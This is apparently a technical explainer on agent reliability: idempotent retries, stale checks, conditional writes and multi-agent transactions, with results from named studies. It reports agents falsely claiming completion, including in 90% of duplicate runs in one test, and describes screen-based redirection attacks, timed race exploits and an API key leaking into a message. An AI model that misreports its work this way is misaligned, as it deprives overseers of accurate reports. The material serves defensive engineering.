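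Xu compared four versions of the runtime. The simplest ran actions even without valid permission. The second rejected such actions, and the third also kept lasting records of permissions and an ordinary log. The full version had a ledger, a target that recognised repeated actions, reconciliation after a crash, and sealed evidence that would reveal tampering. Xu then removed the ledger, the reconciliation or the seals from the full version to see what each contributed.

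| Version | Trials with repeated effects | Effects with no final ledger entry |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler versions | 117/200 | 100/100 |
| Full version | 0/200 | 0/100 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0/200 | 100/100 |
| Full version without the ledger | 0/300 | 170/170 |
| Full version without sealed evidence | 0/100 | 0/70 |

The counts were the same on both platforms. The contrast between 117 and 0 is the least surprising result, since the simpler versions could not recognise a repeat. The version without reconciliation is more informative. It never duplicated an action, but when it crashed after the target had acted, the outcome stayed ambiguous in all 100 trials. In the shop example, no customer would receive $80, but nobody could tell which customers had received $40.

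Removing the ledger also caused no duplicates, because the target still recognised repeated actions. But the runtime recovered without help in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version. Xu removed four related functions together, so the result doesn't show which matters most.

Xu could not confirm that replies had been lost or delayed as planned in the original trials, so Xu ran another 500 trials on each platform. Each simpler version repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials, while the full version never did. All the repeated effects were alerts and tickets. The simpler versions never moved a case twice, because the target accepted a move only if the case was still in the expected earlier state.

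The simplest version carried out all 100 of the unauthorised actions that Xu tried, and the second blocked them all with no measurable loss of speed. The full version had about one-seventh of the simplest version's throughput, with 3.0 actions a second instead of 20.6 on Windows and 42 instead of 319 on Linux. Three a second is ample for a shop that pays ten refunds a minute, but an agent that updates thousands of records might need to reserve the ledger for actions that it can't undo.

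The full version also reduces availability, because it does not mark an action complete until it has saved the evidence. When Xu made that step fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved on each platform, since the runtime saved the evidence only after contacting the target. A full disk at the shop could therefore leave a morning's refunds paid but unconfirmed.

The study repeats the same 24 cases throughout, so it is small despite its many trials. Both platforms ran the same inputs, so their agreement shows that the software is consistent but isn't an independent replication. One research team built the runtime, the target and the record of effects. The target honoured its idempotency keys and answered status queries, which a real provider may not do. No model ran during the fault trials, so they don't show how an agent would react to an ambiguous result. Xu has not released the data or code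 and holds a patent on a related system.

*UndoBench* (2026) supports the distinction between preventing duplicates and recovering from faults. Agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing failed, but only 39.0% when the test introduced faults. Of the tasks agents could complete without a fault, simple retrying recovered 42.8%, and adding idempotency raised this to 53.5%.

### Asking, waiting, retrying or stopping

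What the agent should do after a timeout depends mostly on what the provider offers.

| What the provider offers | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| It recognises the key, and the key is still valid | Send the same request again |
| A status query shows whether the original request has ended | Ask, and resend only if it ended without paying |
| A lookup shows only finished refunds, but there is a known maximum processing time | Wait for that time plus the lookup's lag, then check |
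| None of these | Leave the refund unresolved and pass it to a person |

The choice is harder when the refund is one of several steps with a deadline, because waiting for one step can use up the time for another. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, built a controller for this problem. It lists every situation consistent with what the agent has seen. For the timed-out refund, the request may never have arrived, it may be pending, or the refund may have been paid. The controller can query, wait, send a request, compensate or hand the task to a person. It rules out any action that would break a safety rule in any listed situation, however unlikely. A planner then looks up to six decisions ahead for the action most likely to end in a provably safe completion. After each reply, the controller removes situations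 that no longer fit and chooses again.

Zhu and colleagues tested the controller on 37 simulated cases drawn from 20 scenarios. It safely completed 28, as did each of three simpler methods that used the same safety check, including a fixed set of rules. The controller incurred 188 units of simulated fees, against 192 for the rules, but needed 9.5 seconds of computing instead of 0.14, so a shop would probably do as well with the rules.

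In three of the nine remaining cases, the provider offered no status query, and none of the methods could complete the task safely. In one, the action had taken effect, but the controller had no evidence of this and correctly left the task unresolved.

In a second experiment, two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each attempted 29 cases twice, once with the planner's advice and once with only the evidence. A safety check could block their proposals in both conditions. The models safely completed 30 of 58 attempts with the advice and 9 of 58 without it. With the advice, their unsafe proposals fell from 317 to 123, and their false claims of completion fell from 218 to 76. The safety check stopped all the unsafe proposals from running, including the 123 made with the advice.

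These results depend on information a real shop wouldn't have. Zhu and colleagues gave the controller every possible outcome in advance, including how later attempts could end, and no payment provider publishes that. They had also developed the planner using the same types of task. They didn't test giving the models advice from the fixed rules, which might have helped just as much. Stronger models may gain less, since those in Li's tests already checked before retrying when a check could help.

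Safety software can also make an agent less careful. Li gave GPT-6 Sol a tool layer with a notice that it would check before any identical retry. When requests were still on their way, which the layer's check couldn't detect either, the model asked a person in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Software would avoid this effect if it added idempotency keys without telling the agent, or if it reported that the outcome was unknown without indicating that it would resolve it.

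A shop shouldn't rely on the agent to report a problem. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The ledger is a better basis for handing a case to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handoff include the exact requests, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished work and the permitted next steps. In the headphones case, a clerk would learn that the agent requested one $40 refund at 10:01, that no reply came, and that the provider may or may not have paid. The handoff would also include an instruction not to offer store credit until the provider's statement shows whether it paid.

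## Why can a check be out of date by the time the agent acts?

An order can change after the agent checks it, while the refund waits for a clerk, a reply or the agent's next step. For example, the warehouse might ship the parcel just before the agent refunds it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, which researchers studied in file systems long before AI agents existed.

### From file names to orders

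*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes flaws in which a name comes to refer to a different object between one use and the next. On a Unix computer, a program with special privileges might check that a user may write to the file "report" and then open "report". If someone points that name at another file in between, the program opens a file it never checked. Bishop and Dilger developed a method for finding such flaws in program code and used it to find one that nobody had noticed.

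A common remedy is to open the file first and then check the open file, which remains the same file even if the name later points to another one. A refund agent can similarly use a fixed order number. If it checks "the customer's latest order" and then refunds "the customer's latest order", a new order placed in between gets the refund. Using order number 5120 in both steps prevents this, but order 5120 itself can still change between them, for example if the warehouse ships it.

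Conventional software often acts within a fraction of a second of its check. An agent's model has to process the result and generate the next action, which takes seconds. Waiting in a queue behind a velocity cap or for a manager to approve a refund can add hours.

### How likely is a change?

Suppose changes to a record arrive at random, at an average rate of λ an hour. The chance of at least one change during a gap of *t* hours is

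*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

For a record that changes once an hour on average, λ = 1.

| Gap between check and action | Chance of a change |
|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | 0.0019% |
| 1.7 seconds | 0.047% |
| 2 minutes | 3.3% |
| 4 hours | 98% |

If an agent pays 5,000 refunds, each 1.7 seconds after checking the record, about two of the records will change in between, on average. If each refund waits four hours for approval, nearly all the records will have changed. But many changes don't affect whether the shop owes the refund. If only one in twenty does, λ for the relevant changes is 0.05, and the chance of a relevant change over four hours falls to 18%.

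The formula assumes that the change and the refund are independent, which is false when one event causes both. If a customer emails the agent and also phones the shop, the agent and a clerk may both be working on the same refund within minutes, even if orders rarely change in general.

Someone can also make a check out of date deliberately. For example, a customer whose parcel is waiting at a collection point could ask the agent to cancel the order, then pick up the parcel after the agent checks its status but before it cancels the order. Cutting the gap between the check and the action from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds makes an accidental change about 24 times less likely, but it may not reduce the risk as much when a person can predict the agent's timing or try many times.

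### The first tests with agents

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) carried out the first dedicated study of this race in agents that call tools. They took the 66 ordinary tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark that need at least two tool calls. They labelled 56 of these vulnerable, meaning that an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

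One defence was to rewrite the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of tasks with vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53, though no safe task became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong think the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools.

Another approach had GPT-4o judge from the tools' descriptions which pairs were risky to use in sequence, checking every pair, and a monitor then watched for the risky ones. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself. Whether two calls are risky together can depend on what the user asked for, which the tools' descriptions don't show.

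The last defence fused two calls into one tool, so that the second ran without a model step in between. In AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. But the model can't read the first result before the second call runs, so a fused "check order and refund" tool is useful only if its code contains the rule for when to refund.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs in 66 to about five. The 12% figure is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It is close to what the monitor would have flagged by itself, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If the figures count only vulnerabilities the monitor detected, the true shares were much higher. The study counted sequences in which a change could matter but did not make any changes, so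 it measured exposure and not harm.

### Browser and desktop agents

Later work has focused on agents that operate a screen. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found only two about TOCTOU races, *Mind the Gap* and a study of browser agents. Rashidi attributes the races in both papers to the same design fault, software that checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely.

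The browser study is *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed web pages and five real websites. The pages changed in one of three ways while the agent was deciding what to do:

- **Layout.** An advertisement or pop-up appeared where the agent was about to click.
- **Data.** A ticket price rose from $500 to $700 after an agent with a limit of $600 had read it.
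- **Expiry.** A one-time password ran out before the agent submitted it.

All ten agents failed when data changed or a time limit expired. Three of them could handle layout changes because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code rather than by its position on the screen. Like using an order number, this identifies the right item but doesn't detect changes to its data, so an agent could still press the correct "buy" button after the price had changed to $700.

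The results show that the fault is common to many designs, but not how often it causes harm. Jiang and colleagues timed the constructed pages to change while the agent was thinking. The tests on real websites covered only five sites, though Rashidi's summary refers to "many real websites". None of those tests involved a payment, and two only required the agent to report a live price.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents. While the model is thinking, software records changes to the page's content and layout. Just before the agent acts, the software reads the record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check, but in none with it over ten runs of each. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable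 difference.

The check leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action. Jiang and colleagues estimated the risk from someone who tries to hit that gap on purpose. If the agent's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds, a change at a well-chosen time succeeds with probability

*w* / (*b* − *a*)

With thinking times of 10 to 15 seconds, this is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In a live test, changes at a fixed time succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials and changes at random times in 3 of 1,000. Both rates are below 2.6%, probably because real thinking times vary more than the model assumes. At 0.2% per attempt, a person who can try 1,000 times has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, so a cap on repeated attempts would help.

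Newer models have not removed the delay. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026; not the Xu behind the ledger experiment) reports timings for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The time from screenshot to action averaged 6.51 seconds and reached 13.23 seconds. These tasks are too different from those in *Mind the Gap* for a direct comparison.

Xu also tested a check that compares a new screenshot with the old one before each action. It stopped all 180 attempts to redirect the agent with something visible on the screen. When the page's behaviour changed but its appearance didn't, the check stopped only one of 45 attempts, and that was a coincidence. A check just before acting covers only the facts it includes. Refreshing the shop's order page, for example, would not reveal a shipment that the warehouse had not yet entered.

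### Can the model decide when to look again?

An agent could read the order again whenever its information seems old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can judge when to do this. In each test conversation, the agent had already looked something up, and the user returned after a delay with a related question. The agent could answer from the earlier result or call the tool again, and people had judged which was better in each case.

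None of the 18 models tested scored above 65%, even when every message carried a timestamp. Guessing scores 50%. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not they should have. A general reminder about elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped some of the stronger reasoning models, and extra training greatly improved several small ones.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at judging when to check again. Even with perfect judgement, the data could change in the seconds between the new check and the action. For a refund, it is safer to have ordinary software check every time.

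### When an approval goes stale

Human approval usually creates the longest gap between the check and the action. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent gets approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid, and then the company blocks the vendor. The request has not changed, but the company no longer wants to pay the invoice.

Their software ties each approval to the state of the task and the version of the agent's plan when the approval is given. Each approval also has an expiry time and can be used only once. If the state changes, the approval no longer works. The software marks an approval as used before the action starts, so it can't be reused after a crash or in a retry. But if the crash happens before any money moves, someone has to approve the payment again.

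*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) ties an approval to the exact item the reviewer saw. The software stores a fingerprint of that item, along with the evidence and the version of the company's policy. Only a small adapter holds the credential needed to act, and it compares the request with the stored approval before acting. If an agent changes an approved $40 refund to $400, the adapter refuses it. But the design doesn't freeze outside records, so the warehouse could ship the order after the approval and the refund would still go out. It also uses the policy version in force when the transaction began, so a lower refund limit adopted after that would not apply.

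*Right to History* (2026) describes a design for controlling agents in which an action held for approval must pass all the checks again after it is approved and before it runs, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. One marker prevents the software from holding the action a second time, and another prevents it from charging the agent's budget twice. If nobody responds to the approval request within a set time, the software rejects the request.

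Checking again at release shortens the gap between check and action from hours to milliseconds or seconds. The gap remains because the software still reads the facts in one step and acts in another.

### Closing the gap with a conditional write

A conditional write closes the gap completely, because the receiver checks the facts and makes the change in a single step. The shop's order system gives each order a version number and raises it by one with every change. The agent sends the version it read along with its request:

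```
10:00  agent reads order 5120: "unshipped", version 17
10:01  warehouse marks the order "shipped": version 18
10:02  agent sends: set status to "cancelled" if version is 17
       order system finds version 18, changes nothing
       and replies: "order has changed"
```

The agent pays the refund only if the cancellation succeeds. Here it fails, so the agent reads the order again and asks the customer to return the parcel. If the agent's request had arrived first, the order would have become "cancelled" with version 18. The warehouse's request to ship version 17 would then have failed, and the parcel would have stayed on the shelf. This works only if both sides use the condition. A similar condition kept the runtimes in the ledger experiment from moving a case twice.

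On the web, a client can send the version in the If-Match request header. If the version no longer matches, the server returns error 412 and leaves the record unchanged, as http.dev's *HTTP Conditional Requests* explains. The IETF standard recommends such conditions to prevent a "lost update", in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work. However, servers don't have to support the header, as Thomson (2025) confirmed on the mailing list of the IETF's web working group. Before relying on If-Match, a developer should send an outdated version and check that the server refuses it.

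The choice of condition matters most when a person has to approve the refund. Suppose a manager sees version 17 of an order at 10:00 and approves the refund at 14:00. If the order changes once an hour on average, the version will have changed in 98% of cases, often because a clerk added a note. Requiring version 17 would cause the refund to be rejected each time, and the manager would have to approve almost every refund twice. Checking only the relevant facts, such as "status is unshipped and nothing has been refunded", avoids most of these rejections.

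Comparing the status can also miss a change that a version number would catch. If the order ships, comes back damaged and returns to "unshipped", the status matches again, even though the manager might now decide differently. The shop could keep a separate version number that goes up only when the status, price or refund total changes.

After a refusal, the software should show the manager what changed and ask again, because the manager approved the facts in version 17. The agent must not just change the version number to 18 and resend the request.

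A conditional write protects only the record it names. Suppose the shop allows each customer $100 a month in goodwill credit, and two agents handle complaints about different orders from the same customer. Each agent sees that the customer has received no credit so far, and each adds $60 on the condition that the order it is handling hasn't changed. Neither order has changed, so both requests succeed, and the customer receives $120.

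The solution is to have the system that receives the request enforce the rule. The credit system keeps one monthly total for each customer. In a single step, it checks that a new credit would keep the total within $100 and, if so, adds it, so the agents don't need to read the total beforehand. A payment provider can also refuse any refund that would exceed the original payment. But the provider has no record of whether the parcel has shipped, so the shop's order system has to enforce any rule that depends on shipping.

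A condition can pass when it shouldn't if the record it tests is out of date. If the courier takes the parcel at 10:01 but the warehouse doesn't record this until 10:05, the agent's cancellation at 10:02 succeeds because the status is still "unshipped". The warehouse can prevent this by changing the status before it hands over the parcel, and keeping the parcel if the change fails.

### Locks and leases

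The agent could instead lock the order, which stops everyone else from changing it until the agent finishes. This works well for a change that takes milliseconds. But if the agent holds the lock while a manager takes four hours to decide, the warehouse can't ship the order during that time. If the agent crashes, the lock may stay in place until someone removes it.

A lease is a lock that expires, for example after 60 seconds, so a crashed process can't hold it forever. But the expiry allows a new race. Suppose the model takes 90 seconds to decide. The lease runs out after 60, the warehouse takes over the order and ships it, and the agent then cancels the order as if it still held the lease. To prevent this, the order system can number the leases. If the agent holds lease 8 and the warehouse then gets lease 9, the order system rejects any later request that carries the number 8. With a lease,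 as with a conditional write, the system that receives the request therefore has to check that it is still valid.

For most refunds, a conditional write is the better choice because nothing else has to wait while the model runs. A short lock makes sense when the shop expects many conflicts on one record, or when it must change several records together.

| Remedy | What happens to the gap | Main limit |
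|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to watch for changes | Little or no effect in tests | Depends on the model |
| Fuse the check and the action into one tool | Shortens it, to 0.07 seconds in one test | The decision must be in code |
| Check just before acting | Shortens it, to 0.13 seconds in one test | Misses changes it can't see |
| Check again when a held action is released | Removes the approval wait, leaves a short gap | Reads and acts in two steps |
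| Conditional write | Closes it for the facts in the condition | The receiver must support it |
| Rule enforced by the receiver | Closes it for that rule | The receiver must have the facts |
| Lock | Closes it while the lock lasts | Everyone else must wait |
| Lease with a number | Closes it, because the receiver rejects old leases | The receiver must check the number |

### Agents that act on each other's old information

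Agents that share systems can make each other's checks go out of date. The simplest case is the lost update. Suppose a customer has $50 in store credit and two agents both read that balance. One adds $10 and writes $60, then the other adds $5 and writes $55. The customer ends up with $55 instead of $65. A conditional write would have rejected the second agent's change.

The case is harder when the agents change different records. *CoAgent* reports a measured example in which two agents worked on a cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad software version. Agent A had to find and repair them, while Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of the three, which would later receive a small share of customer traffic.

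Agent A listed the services before the trial copy existed. Agent B then read the bad version and built the copy from it, a few seconds before A repaired the original. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the fault and would have served customers. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the good version. Dividing the records between the agents wouldn't have prevented this, because they never wrote to the same record.

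The researchers ran this pair of tasks in five ways:

| Method | Time | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 s | Correct |
| *CoAgent* | 32.8 s | Correct |

Locks failed to save time because agents read widely before they act. Each agent had locked something the other needed to change, so neither could continue, and the software had to cancel B's work and restart it after A finished. Under abort and retry, both agents worked freely, and the software checked at the end whether anything B had read had changed. Something had, so B discarded about 32 seconds of work and started again. Both methods also work only if the software can undo unfinished work, which it can't do once an agent has paid a refund.

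*CoAgent* corrects the agents as they work. It ranks them before they start, and each tool declares which records it reads and changes. When a higher-ranked agent changes a record that a lower-ranked one has read, the software notifies the lower-ranked agent, whose model decides whether the change matters. In the example, B was notified that A had repaired the original service. B then changed the version on the trial copy and kept everything else, finishing the correction 6.4 seconds after A's change. If changes reach a record in the wrong order, the software undoes them and reapplies them in order of rank.

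The ranking prevents endless corrections. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y* and another must set *y* to half of *x*. If each had to respond to the other's changes, they would never stop. With a ranking, only the lower-ranked agent adjusts.

In tests on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials each, uncoordinated agents reached a correct result only 13% of the time. Locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial and were only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after the other. Abort and retry was slower than that baseline and used 1.83 times as much model text. Atomix's tests with competing agents showed a similar pattern of overhead for the two methods. *CoAgent* was 1.4 times as fast as the baseline and used 1.15 times as much text, but its share of correct results was about five percentage points lower.

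Those errors came from the model. In five of 100 trials, an agent received a notice and wrongly decided it didn't matter. The researchers used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and expect stronger ones to make fewer mistakes. They also constructed the pairs so that the tasks would conflict, so coordination should help less with ordinary workloads. No test had more than two agents working at once.

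An error rate of 5% might be acceptable for settings that an agent can correct later, but not for payments. *CoAgent* therefore doesn't let an agent send a payment or an outside email until every higher-ranked agent has finished, so none of them can still change the information it acts on. However, a refund that takes seconds may have to wait for an unrelated task that takes an hour.

The wait also covers only changes made through *CoAgent*'s own tools. If a warehouse worker ships the parcel, or a customer changes the delivery address on the website, that triggers no notice. So the final cancellation request still needs its version number, however well the agents coordinate.

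## Can several actions be made to succeed or fail together?

A conditional write protects one change in one system, but a business traveller booking a flight, a hotel room and a car from three companies may want all of them or none.

A transaction can make several changes within one database succeed or fail together. To move $40 of store credit between two customers, the database must subtract it from one balance and add it to the other. It keeps a log of both changes. If both succeed, the transaction commits and they become permanent. If the machine crashes between the two changes, the database uses the log to undo the subtraction when it restarts. Other users never see the half-finished transfer.

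Outside companies rarely offer anything similar to a customer's agent. The airline and the hotel keep separate databases, so each would have to lock a seat or a room until the other bookings were settled. An agent might need those locks for hours if a manager has to approve the trip. Companies therefore tend to offer separate calls, such as "book" and "cancel", that each take effect immediately.

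### Four methods on one trip

Suppose an agent has to book a flight for $400, a hotel room for $600 and a rental car for $200, then email a client to say when the traveller will arrive. The airline charges $50 to cancel and the hotel charges nothing. The agent books the flight and the room, but the car company has no cars. Without any safeguard, the traveller is left with $1,000 of bookings for a trip that can't go ahead.

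Two-phase commit extends the database transaction to several systems. In the first phase, a coordinator asks all three companies to prepare. Each one checks that it can make the booking, saves the change, locks the seat, room or car, and votes yes or no. A company that votes yes promises to complete the booking later, even after a crash. In the second phase, the coordinator tells everyone to commit if all the votes were yes, and to cancel otherwise. Here the car company votes no, so the other two release their locks and no bookings remain. But if the coordinator crashes after three yes votes, the companies can't tell what it decided, so they have to keep the seat, the room and the car locked until it recovers. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives this blocking and the coordination overhead as reasons to choose a saga for agents.

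A saga gives up the locks. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were concerned with long transactions that tied up a database and delayed shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, with other work free to run in between. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that did. If the steps are *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, with compensations *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ, and step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs

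*C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

When step 3, the car booking, fails, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight, and the traveller loses $50. Meanwhile, another guest may have found the hotel full and gone elsewhere. If the agent had emailed the client before trying to book the car, it could not have taken the message back with any compensating action.

In try-confirm-cancel, the agent first asks each company for a provisional booking. Suppose the airline and the hotel each hold a place for 30 minutes, but the car company can't hold a car. The agent cancels both holds and owes nothing. If a cancellation message gets lost, the hold expires anyway. The confirm step can still leave the traveller with a flight and no room, if the hotel's hold expires after the agent confirms the flight but before the hotel receives its confirmation. The method works only with companies that offer holds.

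A transactional outbox ensures that the email is sent only if the trip is booked. The travel agency uses a single transaction in its own database to mark the trip as booked and add the email to a table of outgoing messages. A separate program then sends the messages in the table. If the agency can't book a car, it never marks the trip as booked, so it doesn't add the email to the table. If the sending program crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it sends the message again, so each message needs an idempotency key.

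| Method | What remains when there is no car | What can remain after a worse failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | Nothing | A locked seat, room and car, if the coordinator crashes |
| Saga | A $50 fee | The $600 room, if its cancellation fails, and any email already sent |
| Try-confirm-cancel | Nothing | A flight without a room, if a hold expires during confirmation |
| Transactional outbox | No email, but the flight and room stay booked | A duplicate email, if the sending program crashes |

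### How Atomix releases a group of actions

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix for agents whose tools offer only ordinary calls. It compensates like a saga and holds messages back like an outbox. It handles the trip in six steps:

1. An adapter around each tool names the records that a call will read or change, and declares whether the effect can be undone.
2. Atomix makes the reversible bookings at once, so the agent receives real confirmation numbers. It holds the email back and tells the agent that the message is queued.
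3. When every call has returned, the software that runs the agents seals the group. No action can join after that, and a late one cancels the whole group.
4. The group waits until earlier work on the same records has finished.
5. Atomix checks whether any record the agent read has changed since. If so, it cancels the group and the agent tries again. A company can add its own check here, for example that the trip is within budget.
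6. If the checks pass, Atomix sends the email and treats the bookings as final. If they fail, it discards the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order.

The fourth step relies on numbering. Each group *T* has a number *e*(*T*) that marks its place in the order of work, and each record *r* has a marker called its frontier. The frontier may reach a number only when every lower-numbered group that touches the record has finished. If *R*(*T*) is the set of records that the group read or changed, the group may commit only when

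frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

Suppose the trip has number 7, and another agent, with number 5, is still working on the same traveller's hotel booking. The frontier for that booking stays at 5 until the other agent finishes, so the trip waits. The frontier can then move to 7. If the other agent changed the booking, the trip's agent has out-of-date information and has to plan again. An agent working on another traveller's booking doesn't delay either of them.

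Like a saga, Atomix can cancel the bookings but can't hide them from the hotel and its other guests before the group commits. If a cancellation fails, Atomix labels the outcome "unresolved" and reports it to the operator. In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues made up to 30% of compensations fail, and the labels were right in all 600 trials at each failure rate. Without the labelling, 36 of 600 trials counted as clean although something was left over.

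### Tests with failing calls

The main experiment ran GPT-4.1 on shop tasks from τ-bench. The researchers made each tool call fail with a set probability. Some calls failed before taking effect, some took effect but the reply was lost, and others timed out or arrived twice. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or other residue.

Atomix's developers compared it with their own simple versions of the older methods. One, checkpoint replay, restores the agent's saved state and runs the steps again. Another locks the record, keeps a log and rolls back after a failure. They repeated the test with website tasks (WebArena) and desktop tasks (OSWorld), using other models.

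| Method | τ-bench, 10% faults | τ-bench, 30% faults | WebArena, 30% faults | OSWorld, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 57% | 37% |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% | 53% | 37% |
| Lock, log and roll back | 33% | 3% | 48% | 32% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% | 18% | 6% |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| No transaction | 27% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

At 30% faults on τ-bench, Atomix had 17 clean successes out of 30 and checkpoint replay had 16, while every other alternative fell to between 0% and 7%. A larger comparison of Atomix and checkpoint replay, with 114 runs each at 10% faults, also found no significant difference. The 0–7% range doesn't apply to the other benchmarks, since locking with a log still had 48% on WebArena.

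Atomix's advantage depends on how calls fail. When the only fault was a lost reply after the action had taken effect, Atomix succeeded in 63% of runs, sagas in 43% and agents without transactions in 30%. When the only fault was a duplicate delivery, no system did better than agents without transactions, which succeeded in 73% of runs, compared with 67% for Atomix. When faults came in bursts of three instead of independently, Atomix succeeded in 20 of 30 runs and agents without transactions in 18. Real outages often come in bursts, so the gap in the table probably overstates the benefit for a typical operator. Mohammadi and colleagues say the fault rate is meant to stress the system, not to estimate real conditions.

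### Tests with emails that cannot be recalled

Atomix's advantage over checkpoint replay appears when an action can't be undone. The Atomix paper tests a workflow that ends in a real email or web message, but introduces a reason to cancel, so no message should go out. Either a tool fails or times out, a record the agent has read changes, a final check refuses the task, or the agent tries several plans at once and chooses a different one.

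| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong class | 300 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Lock, log and roll back | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |

In a matching test with valid messages, every method delivered all 500, so Atomix wasn't simply blocking everything. A saga can follow a mistaken email with an apology, but by then the client has read it. Checkpoint replay went wrong when a tool failed or timed out, because it ran the sending step again.

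For each reason to cancel, a method sent either all 100 messages or none. The test therefore amounts to five cases that each gave the same result 100 times, so the figure of 0 in 500 is weak evidence about other cases. The protection also depends on the action having the right label, since 300 messages were sent under the wrong class.

Try-confirm-cancel and the locking method did equally well because the researchers had written special handling for email. They estimate that try-confirm-cancel needs about 50 lines of code per tool, the locking method 30, and Atomix 17.

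### Tests with competing agents

In another experiment, four agents worked on the same order at once, some trying to cancel it and others to change its delivery address. An order that ended up both cancelled and modified counted as a violation. Without coordination, the agents caused about five violations per run. Locking the order only during each call barely helped, because an agent could read the order, release the lock while it planned, and then overwrite another agent's change.

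Neither Atomix nor a lock held for an agent's whole task had any violations in 100 runs, but agents using the lock waited an average of 112 milliseconds. Even when working on different orders, they waited 45 milliseconds with four agents and 105 with eight. With 64 agents and a single lock for everything, the average wait was 2.4 seconds. Atomix's recorded wait was zero in all these cases because it coordinates each record separately. However, that figure covers only time spent blocked, not the time agents spend redoing work when their information has gone out of date.

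In a combined test, four agents worked on two orders, with injected faults and a final message that they couldn't take back. At 30% faults, 65% of Atomix's runs were free of violations, duplicates and stray messages. Try-confirm-cancel, a lock on the whole task, and checking for changes before each write had rates of 62% or 63%, which were not significantly different from Atomix's. The rate was 24% for sagas and 25% for checkpoint replay. In a smaller version with a real model planning between the read and the write, Atomix waited 635 milliseconds per run, while the whole-task lock waited 1,651.

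A company that already has try-confirm-cancel for its important tools would therefore gain little safety from switching to Atomix. Atomix adds only about 7 millionths of a second to each step, so the extra processing isn't an obstacle. A greater concern is how much the company has to declare correctly. When an adapter named too few records, 66 of 200 trials ended in a violation. Naming too many was safe but made agents wait for each other unnecessarily. When the researchers deliberately moved the frontier forward too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order. The prototype runs as a single process on one machine, and the researchers have tested its protection against duplicates after a crash only in that setting.

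### Checking the whole task before release

Atomix controls when actions take effect and leaves their content to the optional check in step 5. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 deliberately invalid tasks, it committed all of them without that check and none with a suitable one. *Cordon*, a system from June 2026 (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), makes this check the centre of its design.

In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that happen to contain an API key, a secret code that gives access to a service. It summarises the logs, writes a note and prepares a message for the company's chat channel. Each call looks reasonable by itself, but the message is derived from logs that contain the key, and a filter that searches the message for the exact key may miss a reworded or encoded version.

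Cordon treats the whole investigation as one transaction. It gives every tool result an identifier and records which later results, files and messages depend on it. It makes file changes in a separate copy of the workspace, where only the agent can see them, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the complete chain against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. It then either applies the file changes and releases the messages, or discards both. If a person needs to approve something, the approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time. *Agentic Transaction* (2026), which focuses on data-analysis agents, likewise lets a task commit only if the whole task meets its conditions.

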